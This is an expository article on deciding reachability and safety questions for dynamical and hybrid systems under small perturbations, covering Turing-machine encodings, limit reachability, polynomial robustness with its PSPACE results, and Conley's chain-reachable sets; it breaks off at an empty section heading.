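# Delta-decidability and robust reachability: deciding safety questions up to small perturbations

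## Reachability, undecidability and the idea of small perturbations

A dynamical system consists of a set of states and a rule for how the state changes with time. The reachability problem is to decide whether such a system can get from a given start to a given target. Engineers care about it because the target may be a set of states that must never occur, such as an overflowing tank or a car outside its lane. For many kinds of system, no algorithm solves the problem in every instance. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have studied whether this remains true when the system, or the formula that describes it, may change by a small amount. An algorithm often does exist in that setting, but not always, and much depends on what may change.

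### Systems, trajectories and targets

A state is a list of numbers that describes the system completely at one moment, for example the position and speed of a car. If the list has d numbers, the states form a part of d-dimensional space. In discrete time, a map f gives the next state, and a trajectory is the sequence x₀, x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁) and so on. In continuous time, a differential equation ẋ = f(x) gives the velocity at each state, and a trajectory is a curve that satisfies the equation. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete jumps between modes. The standard example, from *The theory of hybrid automata*, is a car engine in which a microprocessor regulates the fuel injection.

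The reachability problem is to decide, given a system, a start and a target, whether some trajectory from the start enters the target. The start and target may be single points or whole regions. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) point out in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* that safety can be stated in the same form, since a system is safe if no trajectory leads from the possible initial states to the bad ones. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) observe in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that many verification tasks for embedded control programs reduce to reachability.

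An algorithm decides a problem if it stops on every instance with the correct answer, yes or no. A problem is undecidable if no such algorithm exists. Only a problem with infinitely many instances can be undecidable, because for any single question some program simply prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which program it is.

Reachability is undecidable even for piecewise-affine maps with rational coefficients. Such a map divides its domain into finitely many polyhedral (flat-sided) regions and applies a different affine rule x → Ax + b in each, which only stretches, rotates, shears and shifts. Every number in A, in b and in the description of the regions is a fraction, so a computer can follow any one trajectory from a rational start without rounding.

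### A Turing machine in two coordinates

The proof uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with finitely many internal states and an unbounded tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At each step, a head reads the symbol in one cell. Depending on that symbol and the internal state, the machine writes a symbol in the cell, moves the head one cell left or right, and enters a new internal state. The computation ends when the machine enters one of its halting states.

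Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides, for every machine and every input, whether the machine halts. If such an algorithm existed, it could be used to build a machine D that takes the description of a machine M, checks whether M halts on its own description, then halts if M would run forever and runs forever if M would halt. Given its own description, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, which is a contradiction. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) illustrates how powerful such an algorithm would be with a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and halts only if it finds one. Deciding whether this machine halts would settle whether the theorem is true, and the theorem had no proof in 1990.

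To carry this over to a piecewise-affine map, we encode the tape and the internal state in the digits of two real numbers, x and y. The tape symbols are 1 and 2, 0 marks a blank cell, and the internal states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The integer part of x is the internal state, and the digits after the decimal point are the symbol under the head followed by the symbols to its right. The digits of y after the decimal point are the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first. For example, if the tape reads 2 1 1 2 2 1 and is blank everywhere else, the head is on the third of these cells, and the machine is in state 3, then x = 3.1221 and y = 0.12.

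Suppose the machine has this instruction: in state 3, on reading 1, write 2, move right and enter state 5. The condition "state 3, reading 1" picks out the region where x lies between 3.1 and 3.2. On that region the instruction amounts to

x → 10x − 26,  y → y/10 + 0.2.

Multiplying x by ten moves its digits one place to the left, which brings the next cell under the head. The constant removes the old symbol and sets the new state. Dividing y by ten makes room for the symbol just written. A left move instead divides x by ten and multiplies y by ten, and the new x must also take over the first digit of y. Each left-moving instruction therefore needs three affine pieces, one for each value of that digit. If the second instruction is "in state 5, on reading 2, write 1, move left and enter state 3", and the first digit of y is 2, the piece is x → x/10 + 2.69, y → 10y − 2. Two steps are shown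 below, with the head's cell in parentheses.

| Step | Tape | State | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 (1) 2 2 1 | 3 | 3.1221 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2 1 2 (2) 2 1 | 5 | 5.221 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 2 1 (2) 1 2 1 | 3 | 3.2121 | 0.12 |

A machine has finitely many instructions, so the map has finitely many pieces. One more piece sends every point that encodes a halting state to the origin. The machine then halts on its input if and only if the trajectory from the corresponding point reaches the origin. An algorithm that decided reachability would therefore also decide halting, which no algorithm can do. If the machine is universal, meaning that it can run any other machine's program, then even for this single fixed map no algorithm decides reachability from every rational starting point.

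This construction has many versions. In *Achilles and the Tortoise Climbing Up the Arithmetical Hierarchy*, Asarin and Maler treat the two halves of the tape as two stacks of binary digits. If the number r encodes a stack, pushing a digit v onto it is r → (r + v)/2, and popping v off is r → 2r − v. They use this encoding for differential equations whose velocity is constant in each of finitely many regions. Such equations can simulate any Turing machine in three dimensions, but in two dimensions reachability is decidable. For maps, Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994) showed in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* that two dimensions suffice. Bazille and colleagues still listed the one-dimensional case of piecewise-affine maps as open in 2016. Moore described, in principle, a smooth three-dimensional potential in which the motion of one particle carries out a universal computation.

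All these codes depend heavily on late digits. Add 0.000000000001 to the x of the example, so that it becomes 3.122100000001. The twelfth digit after the decimal point changes from 0 to 1, so the cell eleven places to the right of the head, formerly blank, now contains a 1. If x were a length in metres, the change would be about a hundredth of the width of an atom. It has no effect at first, but each move to the right multiplies the difference by ten, and after eleven such moves it has grown to 0.1. The head then reads a 1 where it would have read a blank, the point lies in a different region, and a different instruction applies. If the machine halts on a blank and runs forever after a 1, the change has reversed the answer to the reachability question.

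A cleverer code would not remove the difficulty. Because there are infinitely many possible tapes, any code that places them in a bounded region must put some very different tapes arbitrarily close together. Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, note the alternative of coding tapes as whole numbers, which stay at least one unit apart but grow without bound.

Undecidability is different from chaos, as Moore's paper explains. The horseshoe map, a textbook example of chaos, shifts a sequence of digits, and predicting t steps ahead takes roughly t digits of the initial state. But the calculation is trivial, because the i-th digit after t steps is the (i + t)-th digit at the start. Long-term questions about the horseshoe, such as which points are periodic, have easy answers. A map that simulates a Turing machine both shifts and rewrites its digits, and its long-term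 behaviour is undecidable even when the initial state is known exactly. In such a map, nearby trajectories may also separate more slowly than in ordinary chaos, because the machine's head moves back and forth and the stretching partly cancels. Sensitivity to late digits therefore does not by itself produce undecidability. Whether undecidability requires such sensitivity is a separate and harder question.

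### Half an algorithm

For some undecidable problems, an algorithm can still confirm every "yes" answer. Reachability for a piecewise-affine map with rational constants and rational start and target points is one example. The algorithm computes the trajectory step by step, in exact fractions, and stops when it hits the target. If the target is reachable, this happens after finitely many steps. If it is not, the algorithm usually runs forever, and however long it has run, that alone does not show that the target is unreachable, because the trajectory may hit it on the next step.

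A problem is semidecidable (Σ⁰₁) if some algorithm confirms every yes-instance but may run forever on a no-instance. Older papers use the term "recursively enumerable", and newer ones use "computably enumerable". A problem is co-semidecidable (Π⁰₁) if some algorithm confirms every no-instance but may run forever on a yes-instance. Halting is semidecidable, and its negation, running forever, is co-semidecidable.

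A problem is decidable if one algorithm, A, can confirm every yes-instance and another, B, can confirm every no-instance. Given an instance, we alternate between one step of A and one step of B. Since the true answer is either yes or no, one of the algorithms stops after finitely many steps, and the one that stops gives the answer. We don't need to know in advance how long this will take.

Simulation can confirm that a target is reachable, at least for systems like these maps, whose steps a computer can carry out exactly. The undecidability proof implies that no procedure can confirm every case of unreachability for all piecewise-affine maps. A proof of decidability for a narrower class of systems therefore needs a method that confirms every case of unreachability within that class.

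### The conjecture about infinite precision

No physical device stores a tape in the far decimal places of a coordinate, and people who built verification tools noticed that the tools often terminated on the systems they tried. Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, report a "folklore conjecture" dating from the first undecidability results on hybrid systems. It held that undecidability comes from instability, lack of robustness and sensitivity to initial values, and that it never occurs in "real" systems. Fränzle (1999), in *Analysis of hybrid systems*, published one of the early versions. His procedure for checking the safety of certain hybrid systems can fail only where safety depends on the complete absence of noise, which he thought unlikely in practice. Henzinger and Raskin (2000), in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, cite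 Fränzle for the conjecture that undecidability is due to the models' ability to distinguish points in time with infinite precision. More than twenty years later, Blanc and Bournez still described undecidability, "somehow informally", as an artefact of a theory that always assumes exactness.

The conjecture includes the mathematical claim that wherever reachability is undecidable, arbitrarily small changes alter the answer to some reachability question. It also includes the empirical claim that the systems people build are not sensitive in this way. A proof of the mathematical claim would leave the empirical one open.

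The digit code makes the mathematical claim plausible but does not prove it, because it shows only that one way of establishing undecidability relies on fragile systems. Another construction might store the tape so that every sufficiently small error is harmless, and undecidability would then persist despite the noise. Proving that no such construction exists, or building one, first requires a definition of a small change.

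Bazille and colleagues study continuous piecewise-affine maps on a bounded domain in which every step rounds each coordinate down to a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ, for a given n. Only finitely many states remain, so every trajectory eventually repeats and reachability becomes decidable. In two or more dimensions it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. The answer applies only to the chosen grid, and the exact system or the same map on a finer grid may behave differently. Henzinger and Raskin distinguish discretisation, which fixes one precision in advance, from "fuzziness", which keeps time continuous and requires only that some positive tolerance exist, however small.

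### Three places for a perturbation

Asarin and Bouajjani perturb the motion itself. For a map f, the ε-perturbed system allows every sequence of states in which the distance between xₙ₊₁ and f(xₙ) stays below ε. For a differential equation, it allows the velocity to deviate from f(x) by less than ε. New noise can enter at every step, so a perturbed trajectory can end up far from every exact one. A target is reachable in the limit if it is reachable in the ε-perturbed system for every ε > 0, and a system is robust if reachability in the limit agrees with exact reachability.

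Henzinger and Raskin keep the system's dynamics exact but change which trajectories are accepted. Their systems produce events at certain times, and they accept or reject trajectories in tubes, which are sets of trajectories with the same events at nearly the same times. An accepted trajectory therefore no longer counts if none of its neighbours are accepted.

The perturbation can also go into a formula. The statement "Some trajectory of at most k steps leads from the start to the target" can be written with equations and inequalities over the real numbers, each of which can be loosened by an amount δ. This includes the conditions that describe the start and the target, which ε does not loosen. An algorithm then has to distinguish true formulas from formulas that are false by a margin of δ, and either answer is acceptable for a formula that is false by less than that. *A Robust Interpretation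 of Duration Calculus* applies a related idea to a logic for the timing of embedded systems, where a formula is robustly valid if it stays valid under small changes in its constants. The "ultimate hope" expressed there is that such notions, besides being more relevant to engineering, make decidability easier to obtain.

These choices lead to different theorems. Asarin and Bouajjani, who perturbed the motion, compared their result with Henzinger's earlier result on perturbed trajectories and remarked that a small difference in the definitions had drastically changed the outcome.

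## A piecewise-affine map with noise at every step

Adding arbitrarily small noise to a piecewise-affine map changes which reachability answers an algorithm can confirm, but it does not make reachability decidable. For an exact map, simulation can confirm every case where the target is reachable, but no algorithm can confirm every case where it is unreachable. Asarin and Bouajjani proved that for limit reachability, where the noise is arbitrarily small but never zero, an algorithm can confirm every unreachable case but none can confirm every reachable one. In a robust system, exact and limit reachability agree, so an algorithm can confirm both answers and reachability is decidable. The argument is easiest to follow on a Turing machine, where their paper also starts.

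### Noise on the far part of a tape

Late digits in the digit code stand for cells far from the head, so the matching noise for a Turing machine changes only those cells. In the n-perturbed version of a machine, noise may overwrite any cells more than n places from the head with any symbols before every step. It cannot change the internal state or the 2n + 1 cells around the head, so a larger n means less noise. The perturbed machine has many possible runs on the same input, and it accepts the input if at least one of them ends in an accepting state, meaning a halting state that counts as a yes.

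One example is a machine that starts on the first letter of a word made of 1s and 2s, moves right, and accepts as soon as it reads a 1. On the word 222, the exact machine moves past the word and continues over blank cells forever. If noise can overwrite cells more than 1,000 places from the head, it can write a 1 in the cell 1,001 places to the right before the first step, and the machine accepts when the head reaches that cell. The same is true for every distance n, so 222 is accepted in the limit although the exact machine never accepts it.

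Less noise allows fewer runs, so the machine accepts at level n every word that it accepts at level n + 1. Its limit language is the set of words that it accepts at every level. This language includes every word that the exact machine accepts, because the noise may change nothing.

For a fixed n, we can find out whether the perturbed machine accepts a word by tracking only its internal state and the window of 2n + 1 cells around the head. When the head moves one cell to the right, the window moves with it. The cell that enters on the right was n + 1 places from the head before the move, so noise could have put any symbol there, and we allow every symbol. The cell that drops out on the left is now exposed to noise, so we can forget its contents. A machine with three internal states and the symbols 1, 2 and blank has 3 × 3⁵ = 729 combinations of state and window for n = 2, and about 31 billion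 for n = 10. Because the number is finite for every n, the combinations and the moves between them form a finite automaton, which is a machine without a tape, and a search through its graph always ends.

We can therefore test a word at n = 1, 2, 3, ... and stop at the first n for which the perturbed machine has no accepting run on it. This procedure stops on exactly the words outside the limit language, so the limit language is co-semidecidable. If the machine is robust, meaning that its limit language equals its exact language, we can decide membership by alternating between running the exact machine and testing ever larger n. The run eventually accepts any word in the language, and the tests eventually rule out any other word.

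A machine that always halts is robust, because a run that ends in rejection visits only finitely many cells and noise beyond them has no effect. But two machines that answer the same question can differ in robustness, even if the question is easy. The walking machine, which checks whether a word contains a 1, is not robust. If we change it to stop and reject at the first blank, it accepts the same words and is robust.

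### The extra symbol

Without robustness, the limit language can be undecidable. Asarin and Bouajjani show that it can in fact be any co-semidecidable set of words.

Let M be any Turing machine. We may assume that on every word it does not accept, M runs forever and its head travels arbitrarily far, because we can rewrite any machine to behave this way. We build a machine M′ with the same instructions and one extra symbol, #, which occurs in no input and which no instruction writes. The accepting states of M become rejecting states of M′, and M′ accepts only when it reads #.

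Suppose M accepts a word w and its run uses N cells. For n larger than N, noise never touches a cell that the run visits. M′ then reads no #, follows the run of M to its end and rejects. So w is not in the limit language of M′.

Suppose instead that M does not accept w. For any n, noise can write # in the two cells n + 1 places to the left and right of the head before the first step. The head travels arbitrarily far, so it eventually reaches one of these cells, and M′ accepts. This works for every n, so w is in the limit language.

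The limit language of M′ thus consists of exactly the words that M does not accept. Without noise, # never appears on the tape of M′, so M′ accepts no words and the exact question is trivial. But the limit question, which involves arbitrarily small noise, is undecidable if M is universal.

### A grid between two levels of noise

A finite grid can enclose the behaviour of the ε-perturbed map between two levels of noise. The map has infinitely many states, and no finite automaton reproduces it exactly.

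The map f acts on a bounded domain, and we measure the distance between two points by the largest difference in any coordinate. We divide the domain into cells of width at most r, also cutting along the borders of the map's regions so that a single affine rule applies in each cell. We draw an arrow from cell V to cell W if f sends some point of V to a point less than r from some point of W. A computer can check this condition exactly because the image of V and the cell W are polyhedra with rational corners.

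1. Every step of the r-perturbed system follows an arrow. If y lies less than r from f(x), then x and y are themselves the two points that the arrow requires.

2. Every arrow from V to W is a possible step under somewhat larger noise, from any point x of V to any point y of W. The arrow supplies a point x′ in V and a point y′ in W with f(x′) less than r from y′. Let L be the largest factor by which any of the affine rules can stretch a distance. Since x is within r of x′, f(x) is within Lr of f(x′). Since y is within r of y′, the distance from f(x) to y is less than Lr + r + r = (L + 2)r.

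The second property holds for all points of the two cells, so we can follow a path of several arrows and pick any point in each cell along the way. These points form a trajectory from the given start to the given target, with noise below (L + 2)r at each step. Errors do not accumulate along the path, because each step has its own noise allowance.

So if the grid has no path from the start's cell to the target's cell, the target is unreachable with noise r, and therefore also without noise. If the grid has a path, the target is reachable with noise (L + 2)r. (If the start and target share a cell, the path must have at least one arrow.) If a target is unreachable in the limit, then it is unreachable with noise ε for some ε > 0, and no grid with (L + 2)r ≤ ε has a path. An algorithm that repeatedly halves r will eventually find a grid with no path and stop. Limit reachability is therefore co-semidecidable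 for maps as well.

Cutting the cubes along the borders repairs the published proof, which uses plain cubes. Where the map jumps at a border, two points in a cube that crosses the border can have images far apart, so the bound Lr fails. Blanc and Bournez found the published proof ambiguous about whether a transition means one step or several. They wrote a new proof for Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor over the whole domain. Their proof covers curved maps as well as affine ones, but not maps that jump.

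### Simulate for a yes, refine the grid for a no

In each round, the decision procedure for robust systems computes one more step of the exact trajectory and answers yes if the trajectory has hit the target. Otherwise it halves r, searches the new grid, and answers no if there is no path. Any answer it gives is correct, even if the system is not robust. The procedure runs forever only if the exact trajectory never hits the target but the target is reachable in the limit.

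The map x → x/2 on the interval from 0 to 1 shows both kinds of behaviour. From 1, the exact trajectory is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and it never reaches 0. With ε = 0.01, a single push at step 7 can put the state exactly on 0, because the exact trajectory is then at 1/128, or about 0.0078. Noise that pushes downwards at every step gets there at step 6. Smaller noise takes longer, and with ε equal to one millionth, a single push suffices at step 20. Zero is therefore reachable in the limit but not exactly, so this query is not robust. The procedure runs forever because the simulation never hits 0 and every grid has a path to the cell that contains 0.

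Now start from 0.8 and take 0.9 as the target. With ε = 0.01, the next state is below 0.4 + 0.01 = 0.41, the one after that is below 0.215, and all later states stay below 0.41. The target is unreachable, and it remains so for every ε up to 0.45. A coarse grid is enough to prove that the target is unreachable. With ten cells of width 0.1, the cell from 0.8 to 0.9 has arrows only to the three cells between 0.3 and 0.6, and no arrow from any cell below 0.6 leads above 0.6. The search never reaches the cell that begins at 0.9, so the procedure answers no.

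The cells that this search visited form a region that contains the start but not the target, and no step with noise below r leaves it. Anyone can check these facts without repeating the search. Blanc and Bournez prove that a system is robust exactly if, for every rational start and target, either the target is reachable or such a region exists for some noise level. No such region exists for the start 1 and the target 0, because any region that contains 1 and that steps with small noise cannot leave must also contain 0.

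The halving map also shows that decidability does not imply robustness. We can decide exact reachability for it by checking whether the target equals the start divided by a power of two. But the map is not robust, because of queries like the one from 1 to 0.

That query is troublesome largely because its target is a single point. If the target is the interval from 0 to 0.001, the exact trajectory enters it at step 10 and the query is robust. When the map can produce irrational values, Blanc and Bournez need small balls as targets anyway, because no algorithm can tell from approximations whether two real numbers are equal. Their algorithm has to distinguish trajectories that enter the open ball from those that stay outside the closed ball, so they exclude the case in which a trajectory only touches the edge.

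The definition of robustness is one-sided. Every exact trajectory is also a possible trajectory of every perturbed system, so noise can change the answer only from no to yes. The definition doesn't cover the case where a real system misses a target that the exact model hits. This matters little for safety questions, where the target is the set of bad states and the serious mistake is to conclude wrongly that the system can't reach them.

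If we know the noise level ε of a system, we need only one grid, with r = ε/(L + 2). If the search finds a path, noise of ε can drive the system to the target. If it finds none, noise of ε/(L + 2) cannot. The search always ends, whether or not the system is robust. When the target is reachable with noise of ε but not with noise of ε/(L + 2), the search may or may not find a path, and the conclusion we draw is correct either way.

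### A map that drifts downwards

The construction with # has a counterpart for maps, in which slow drift replaces the extra symbol. Asarin and Bouajjani start from a planar map that simulates a machine M and reaches the origin if and only if M accepts. They assume that M either accepts or runs forever. Then they add a third coordinate, the height h, and start every trajectory at h = 2.

While h is above 1, the new map applies the planar map to the first two coordinates and leaves h unchanged. If the first two coordinates come within 0.1 of zero while h is above 1, the new map has no next state and the trajectory ends. The map sends any point with h at or below 1 to the origin of three-dimensional space, which is the target. Without noise, a trajectory that starts at h = 2 stays at h = 2, so it never reaches the target.

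If M runs forever on its input, noise can leave the first two coordinates exact and lower the height by slightly less than ε at every step. After a little more than 1/ε steps, the height is at or below 1, and the next step leads to the target. With ε = 0.01, this takes just over a hundred steps. Smaller noise needs more steps, but M never halts, so the target is reachable in the limit.

If M accepts after T steps, sufficiently small noise cannot lower the height by a whole unit in that time. The noise must also be too small to push the first two coordinates into a wrong region. An error can grow at each step by the largest stretching factor A of the affine rules, so this second condition may require noise on the scale of A⁻ᵀ. Below that level, every perturbed trajectory follows the simulation until it comes close to the planar origin, and ends there.

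Limit reachability for maps can therefore encode every co-semidecidable set, just as exact reachability can encode every semidecidable one. The construction also shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a query is robust. The exact answer here is always no, so the query is robust if and only if the limit answer is also no, which happens if and only if M accepts. An algorithm that decided robustness would then solve the halting problem. The decision procedure for robust systems relies on an assumption that no general test can confirm in advance. In their conclusion, Asarin and Bouajjani leave open which conditions on the written form of a model would guarantee robustness.

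They obtain the same results for linear hybrid automata, in which linear inequalities govern the motion and the jumps, and for differential equations with a constant velocity in each of finitely many regions. Continuous time needs an extra idea because a trajectory that crosses a region in time τ deviates from the exact one by only about τε. Near a corner, τ can be arbitrarily small, so the deviation can be too small to cover a grid cell. The proof therefore uses only the states at border points from which the exact motion continues in a straight line for at least a fixed time. It assumes a positive minimum time between two visits to the same region. This ensures that, in a system with n regions, every trajectory passes at least one of these points while crossing n regions.

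### Precision as memory

A robust system may tolerate a different amount of noise for each start and target, and the definition sets no lower limit. Suppose the machine in the drifting map accepts after a billion steps. The query is robust, but noise of two billionths per step changes the answer, because the height falls by one unit before the machine finishes. Halting times can grow faster than any computable function of the input, and the tolerated noise can shrink just as fast.

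Blanc and Bournez therefore ask how small the noise has to be compared with the length of the query. Let n be the number of binary digits needed to write the start and the target. A system is polynomially robust if there is a polynomial p such that noise of size 2^(−p(n)) never changes the answer. This is a weak requirement by physical standards, since with p(n) = n and a query of 100 binary digits, the system only has to tolerate noise of about 10⁻³⁰.

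They prove that reachability in such a system is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. The theorem assumes that the domain is a closed box with rational corners and that the map is Lipschitz, sends rational points to rational points, and can be computed in polynomial time.

The proof uses the grid again. To resolve noise of size 2^(−p(n)), the cells must be about 2⁻ᵐ wide, where m exceeds p(n) only by a constant. In d dimensions this gives about 2^(dm) cells, too many to store. But the name of one cell takes only dm bits, and the search for a path needs to store only a few names at a time. To check whether a path of at most 2ᵗ arrows leads from U to V, the algorithm tries every cell W as a midpoint. It checks for a path of at most 2^(t−1) arrows from U to W, then reuses the same memory to check for one from W to V. Each check splits in the same way until only single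 arrows are left, which the algorithm computes from the map as needed.

A unit square divided into cells of width 2⁻²⁰ has about a trillion cells. Each cell's name takes 40 bits, the splitting goes 40 levels deep, and each level stores three names. That comes to 4,800 bits, or 600 bytes, plus some working space for computing the map. The method saves memory but can take an extremely long time, because it keeps repeating the same checks.

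Noise of size 2⁻ᵐ blurs every digit beyond about the m-th, so each coordinate holds about m reliable bits, however many digits the exact number has. Precision therefore determines the amount of memory. The same is true of a Turing machine, where the n-perturbed machine has 2n + 1 reliable cells. Blanc and Bournez show that a problem is in PSPACE if and only if some machine solves it and still gives the same answers when noise may overwrite everything beyond a polynomial distance from the head. Bazille and colleagues proved PSPACE-completeness for piecewise-affine maps rounded to a grid fixed in advance, which is consistent with this link between precision and memory.

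Precision corresponds to memory, and the length of a trajectory corresponds to time. Blanc and Bournez (2024), in *Quantifiying the Robustness of Dynamical Systems*, state both correspondences, with PSPACE for precision and PTIME, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, for length or time. Their time perturbation of a Turing machine leaves the first n steps exact, then lets the internal state change arbitrarily, even to an accepting state. A problem is in PTIME if and only if some machine solves it and gives the same answers under this perturbation for some polynomial n. The perturbation acts as a deadline for rejecting an input, because it can make a machine that has not rejected within n steps accept.

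For maps, they limit the length of the trajectory, which is the sum of the distances between successive states. This limit yields PTIME only if the length of each step is at least one divided by a polynomial in the size of the current state's description, and at most such a polynomial. The halving map violates this condition. Starting from 1, it takes infinitely many steps of length 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to a total length of 1, so bounding the length does not bound the number of steps.

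### How hard robust reachability is

Membership in PSPACE puts an upper limit on the problem's difficulty. Blanc and Bournez also show that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into reachability for a polynomially robust piecewise-affine map. In the preprint *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (revised September 2026), Blanc proves completeness for smooth maps and extends the result to continuous time. Computer scientists generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves any PSPACE-complete problem.

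In the basic version, an instance consists of a map on a closed rational box, a starting point, a smaller closed box as the target, and a number p. The question is whether the system can reach the target with noise 2⁻ᵖ. The map must be a smooth function built by composition from addition, subtraction, division by two and by three, the constants 0 and 1, the selection of a coordinate, and the hyperbolic tangent. The instance also comes with a promise that the system is polynomially robust, which the algorithm does not have to check. The input gives p in unary, as p strokes, because otherwise a short input could require enormous precision. For example, 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits, but a grid at noise 2^(−1,000,000) needs cell names of more than a million bits.

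To prove hardness, Blanc encodes the configurations of a machine that uses at most S cells in base 4, with the digits 1 and 3 for symbols and 0 for a blank. The codes of two different configurations are then at least 4^(−(S+1)) apart, and the accumulated noise has to stay below this gap. A move of the head multiplies the error on one half of the tape by four and divides the error on the other half by four. The head never gets more than S cells away from where it was, so moves in opposite directions cancel and no single error grows by more than a factor of 4ˢ. If the error instead grew fourfold at every step, T steps would require noise below 4⁻ᵀ, and the precision would no longer be polynomial because T can be exponential in S. After t steps, the total error is at most (t + 1) × 4ˢ times the error introduced per step. If a machine with S cells halts, it does so within exponentially many steps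 in S, so noise of about 2^(−9S) is small enough. The target is a small box around the code of the accepting configuration, and a perturbed trajectory enters it if and only if the machine accepts. For a machine with an unlimited tape, S has no bound and the gap shrinks to zero, so the same construction does not restore undecidability.

The other completeness results concern starts and targets that are arbitrary real numbers. No machine can read such a number in full, so the algorithm requests approximations as precise as it needs, and its memory must be polynomial in the length of the input and of the approximations it receives. Blanc proves completeness for the corresponding version of PSPACE, again for polynomially robust systems on closed rational boxes with p in unary, and with Lipschitz dynamics. This holds for both maps and differential equations, with no time limit in the input. For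 differential equations, the proof keeps two copies of the state. During one half of each time unit, the first copy moves towards the next state of the discrete system while the second stays almost still, and during the other half the second catches up with the first. A rounding function removes the small errors each time, before they add up.

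## Smooth maps and flows: the chain-reachable set

Small noise can add unreachable states to the reachable set even in a smooth map, which has no borders between regions, and in a flow, the motion under a differential equation, which has no separate steps. In dynamical systems theory, limit reachability is called chain reachability, after the chains that the mathematician Charles Conley used in a 1978 monograph, more than twenty years before Asarin and Bouajjani's paper. His theory shows where in the state space noise can matter. Pieter Collins later showed that an algorithm that works from approximations cannot enclose the reachable states more tightly than the chain-reachable set does.

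### Chains and recurrence

For a map f, an ε-chain from x to y is a finite sequence x = x₀, x₁, ..., xₙ = y, with at least one step, in which the distance from f(xᵢ) to xᵢ₊₁ is always less than ε. *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (Franks, 2017) takes this definition from Conley. The ε-chains are exactly the trajectories of the ε-perturbed system. A point y is chain-reachable from x if an ε-chain leads from x to y for every ε > 0. We also count x as chain-reachable from itself. A point is chain recurrent if, for every ε > 0, an ε-chain leads from it back to itself. Fixed and periodic points are chain recurrent, but other points can be too. Under the map x → x on an interval, no point moves, but noise can carry the state from any point to any other and back.

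In continuous time, a chain follows the flow exactly for at least a fixed time T, jumps by less than ε, then repeats. Only the last stretch of flow may be shorter than T. Without this minimum time, a chain could make any number of jumps in zero time and so travel anywhere, even against the flow.

In the ε-perturbed flow, the velocity may deviate by less than ε at every moment, but the state never jumps. If the velocity is Lipschitz with constant K, these deviations shift the state by at most ε(e^(KT) − 1)/K over a time T, and one small jump can produce the same shift. Conversely, a small extra velocity over a time T can replace a small jump. The two definitions therefore give the same chain-reachable points as ε goes to zero.

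Let R(ε) be the set of points that the ε-perturbed system can reach from a given start. The chain-reachable set is defined as the intersection of R(ε) over all ε > 0. On a compact domain (in ordinary space, a closed and bounded one), it is also the limit of these sets as ε shrinks to 0, meaning that R(ε) lies within any given positive distance of the chain-reachable set once ε is small enough.

To see why, let y be a point in the closure of R(ε), which is R(ε) together with its boundary points. Some ε-chain ends less than ε away from y. Redirecting its last jump to y keeps that jump shorter than 2ε, so y belongs to R(2ε). The closures therefore have the same intersection as the sets. Suppose that R(ε) had points outside the margin for every ε. On a compact domain, these points would accumulate at a point outside the margin that lies in every closure. That point would be chain-reachable, which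 is a contradiction because the margin surrounds all chain-reachable points.

### Past a fixed point in 310 steps

The map f(x) = x + x² shows how much noise can add to the reachable set. We start at −1/2 and replace any value above 1/2 by 1/2, so that the domain is the interval from −1/2 to 1/2. The exact trajectory is −1/2, −1/4, −3/16, −39/256, … Each step adds x², so the trajectory rises towards 0, but it never reaches 0 because x(1 + x) is negative whenever x is between −1 and 0. After 310 steps it is at about −0.003.

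Now let noise push the state upwards by just under ε at every step. Far from 0, the push makes little difference. Close to 0, the map's own step x² is smaller than the push, and the noise carries the state across. On the other side, x² is positive again and moves the state further away from 0. We can estimate the number of steps from the flow ẋ = x² + ε, which takes the time

∫ dx/(x² + ε) = (2/√ε) arctan(1/(2√ε)) ≈ π/√ε − 4

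to get from −1/2 to 1/2. For ε = 10⁻⁴ this is about 310 steps, and the state spends half of them within 0.01 of zero. For ε = 10⁻⁶ it takes about 3,140 steps. The number grows without limit as ε shrinks, but it is finite for every ε above zero, so 1/2 is chain-reachable.

Every point between 0 and 1/2 is chain-reachable as well. If we follow the exact map backwards from such a point, we approach 0. Noise only has to move the state onto this backward trajectory near 0, and iterating the exact map then takes it to the point. The closure of the exact reachable set consists of the forward trajectory and the point 0, whereas the chain-reachable set also contains the whole interval from 0 to 1/2.

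As the noise shrinks to zero, the set reachable from 1 under the halving map x → x/2 shrinks to the exact trajectory plus the point 0, which is already in the trajectory's closure.

### Where the extra points lie

For a continuous map on a compact domain, the extra points are all chain-reachable from the limit points of the exact trajectory, which are the points it approaches again and again. Suppose y is chain-reachable from x but is not on the exact trajectory. Over any fixed number of steps, a chain with very small jumps stays close to the exact states. As ε shrinks, the chains to y must therefore grow longer and follow the exact trajectory for more steps before they depart from it. So y is chain-reachable from every state of the exact trajectory and from every limit point. The limit points are also chain recurrent, because the trajectory returns close to them and one small jump closes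 the loop. In the example, the only limit point is 0, and noise reaches the points from 0 to 1/2 by way of 0.

Conley's main theorem is that on a compact space there is a continuous function, called a complete Lyapunov function, that stays constant on each group of chain-recurrent points that can chain-reach one another and strictly decreases along the motion everywhere else. Franks gives a proof for continuous maps with continuous inverses. Norton (1995) proposed calling Conley's result *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems*, which is also the title of his paper. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Chain recurrence*, a system outside the chain-recurrent set behaves like a gradient system, which always moves downhill.

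For the map x + x², capped at 1/2, we can use the function −x. It decreases at every step except at the two fixed points, 0 and 1/2. Where it decreases by at least some fixed positive amount per step, sufficiently small noise cannot reverse the motion. At 0 the decrease is zero, so arbitrarily small noise can determine whether the state stays below 0 or rises above it.

### Computing a set from inside and from outside

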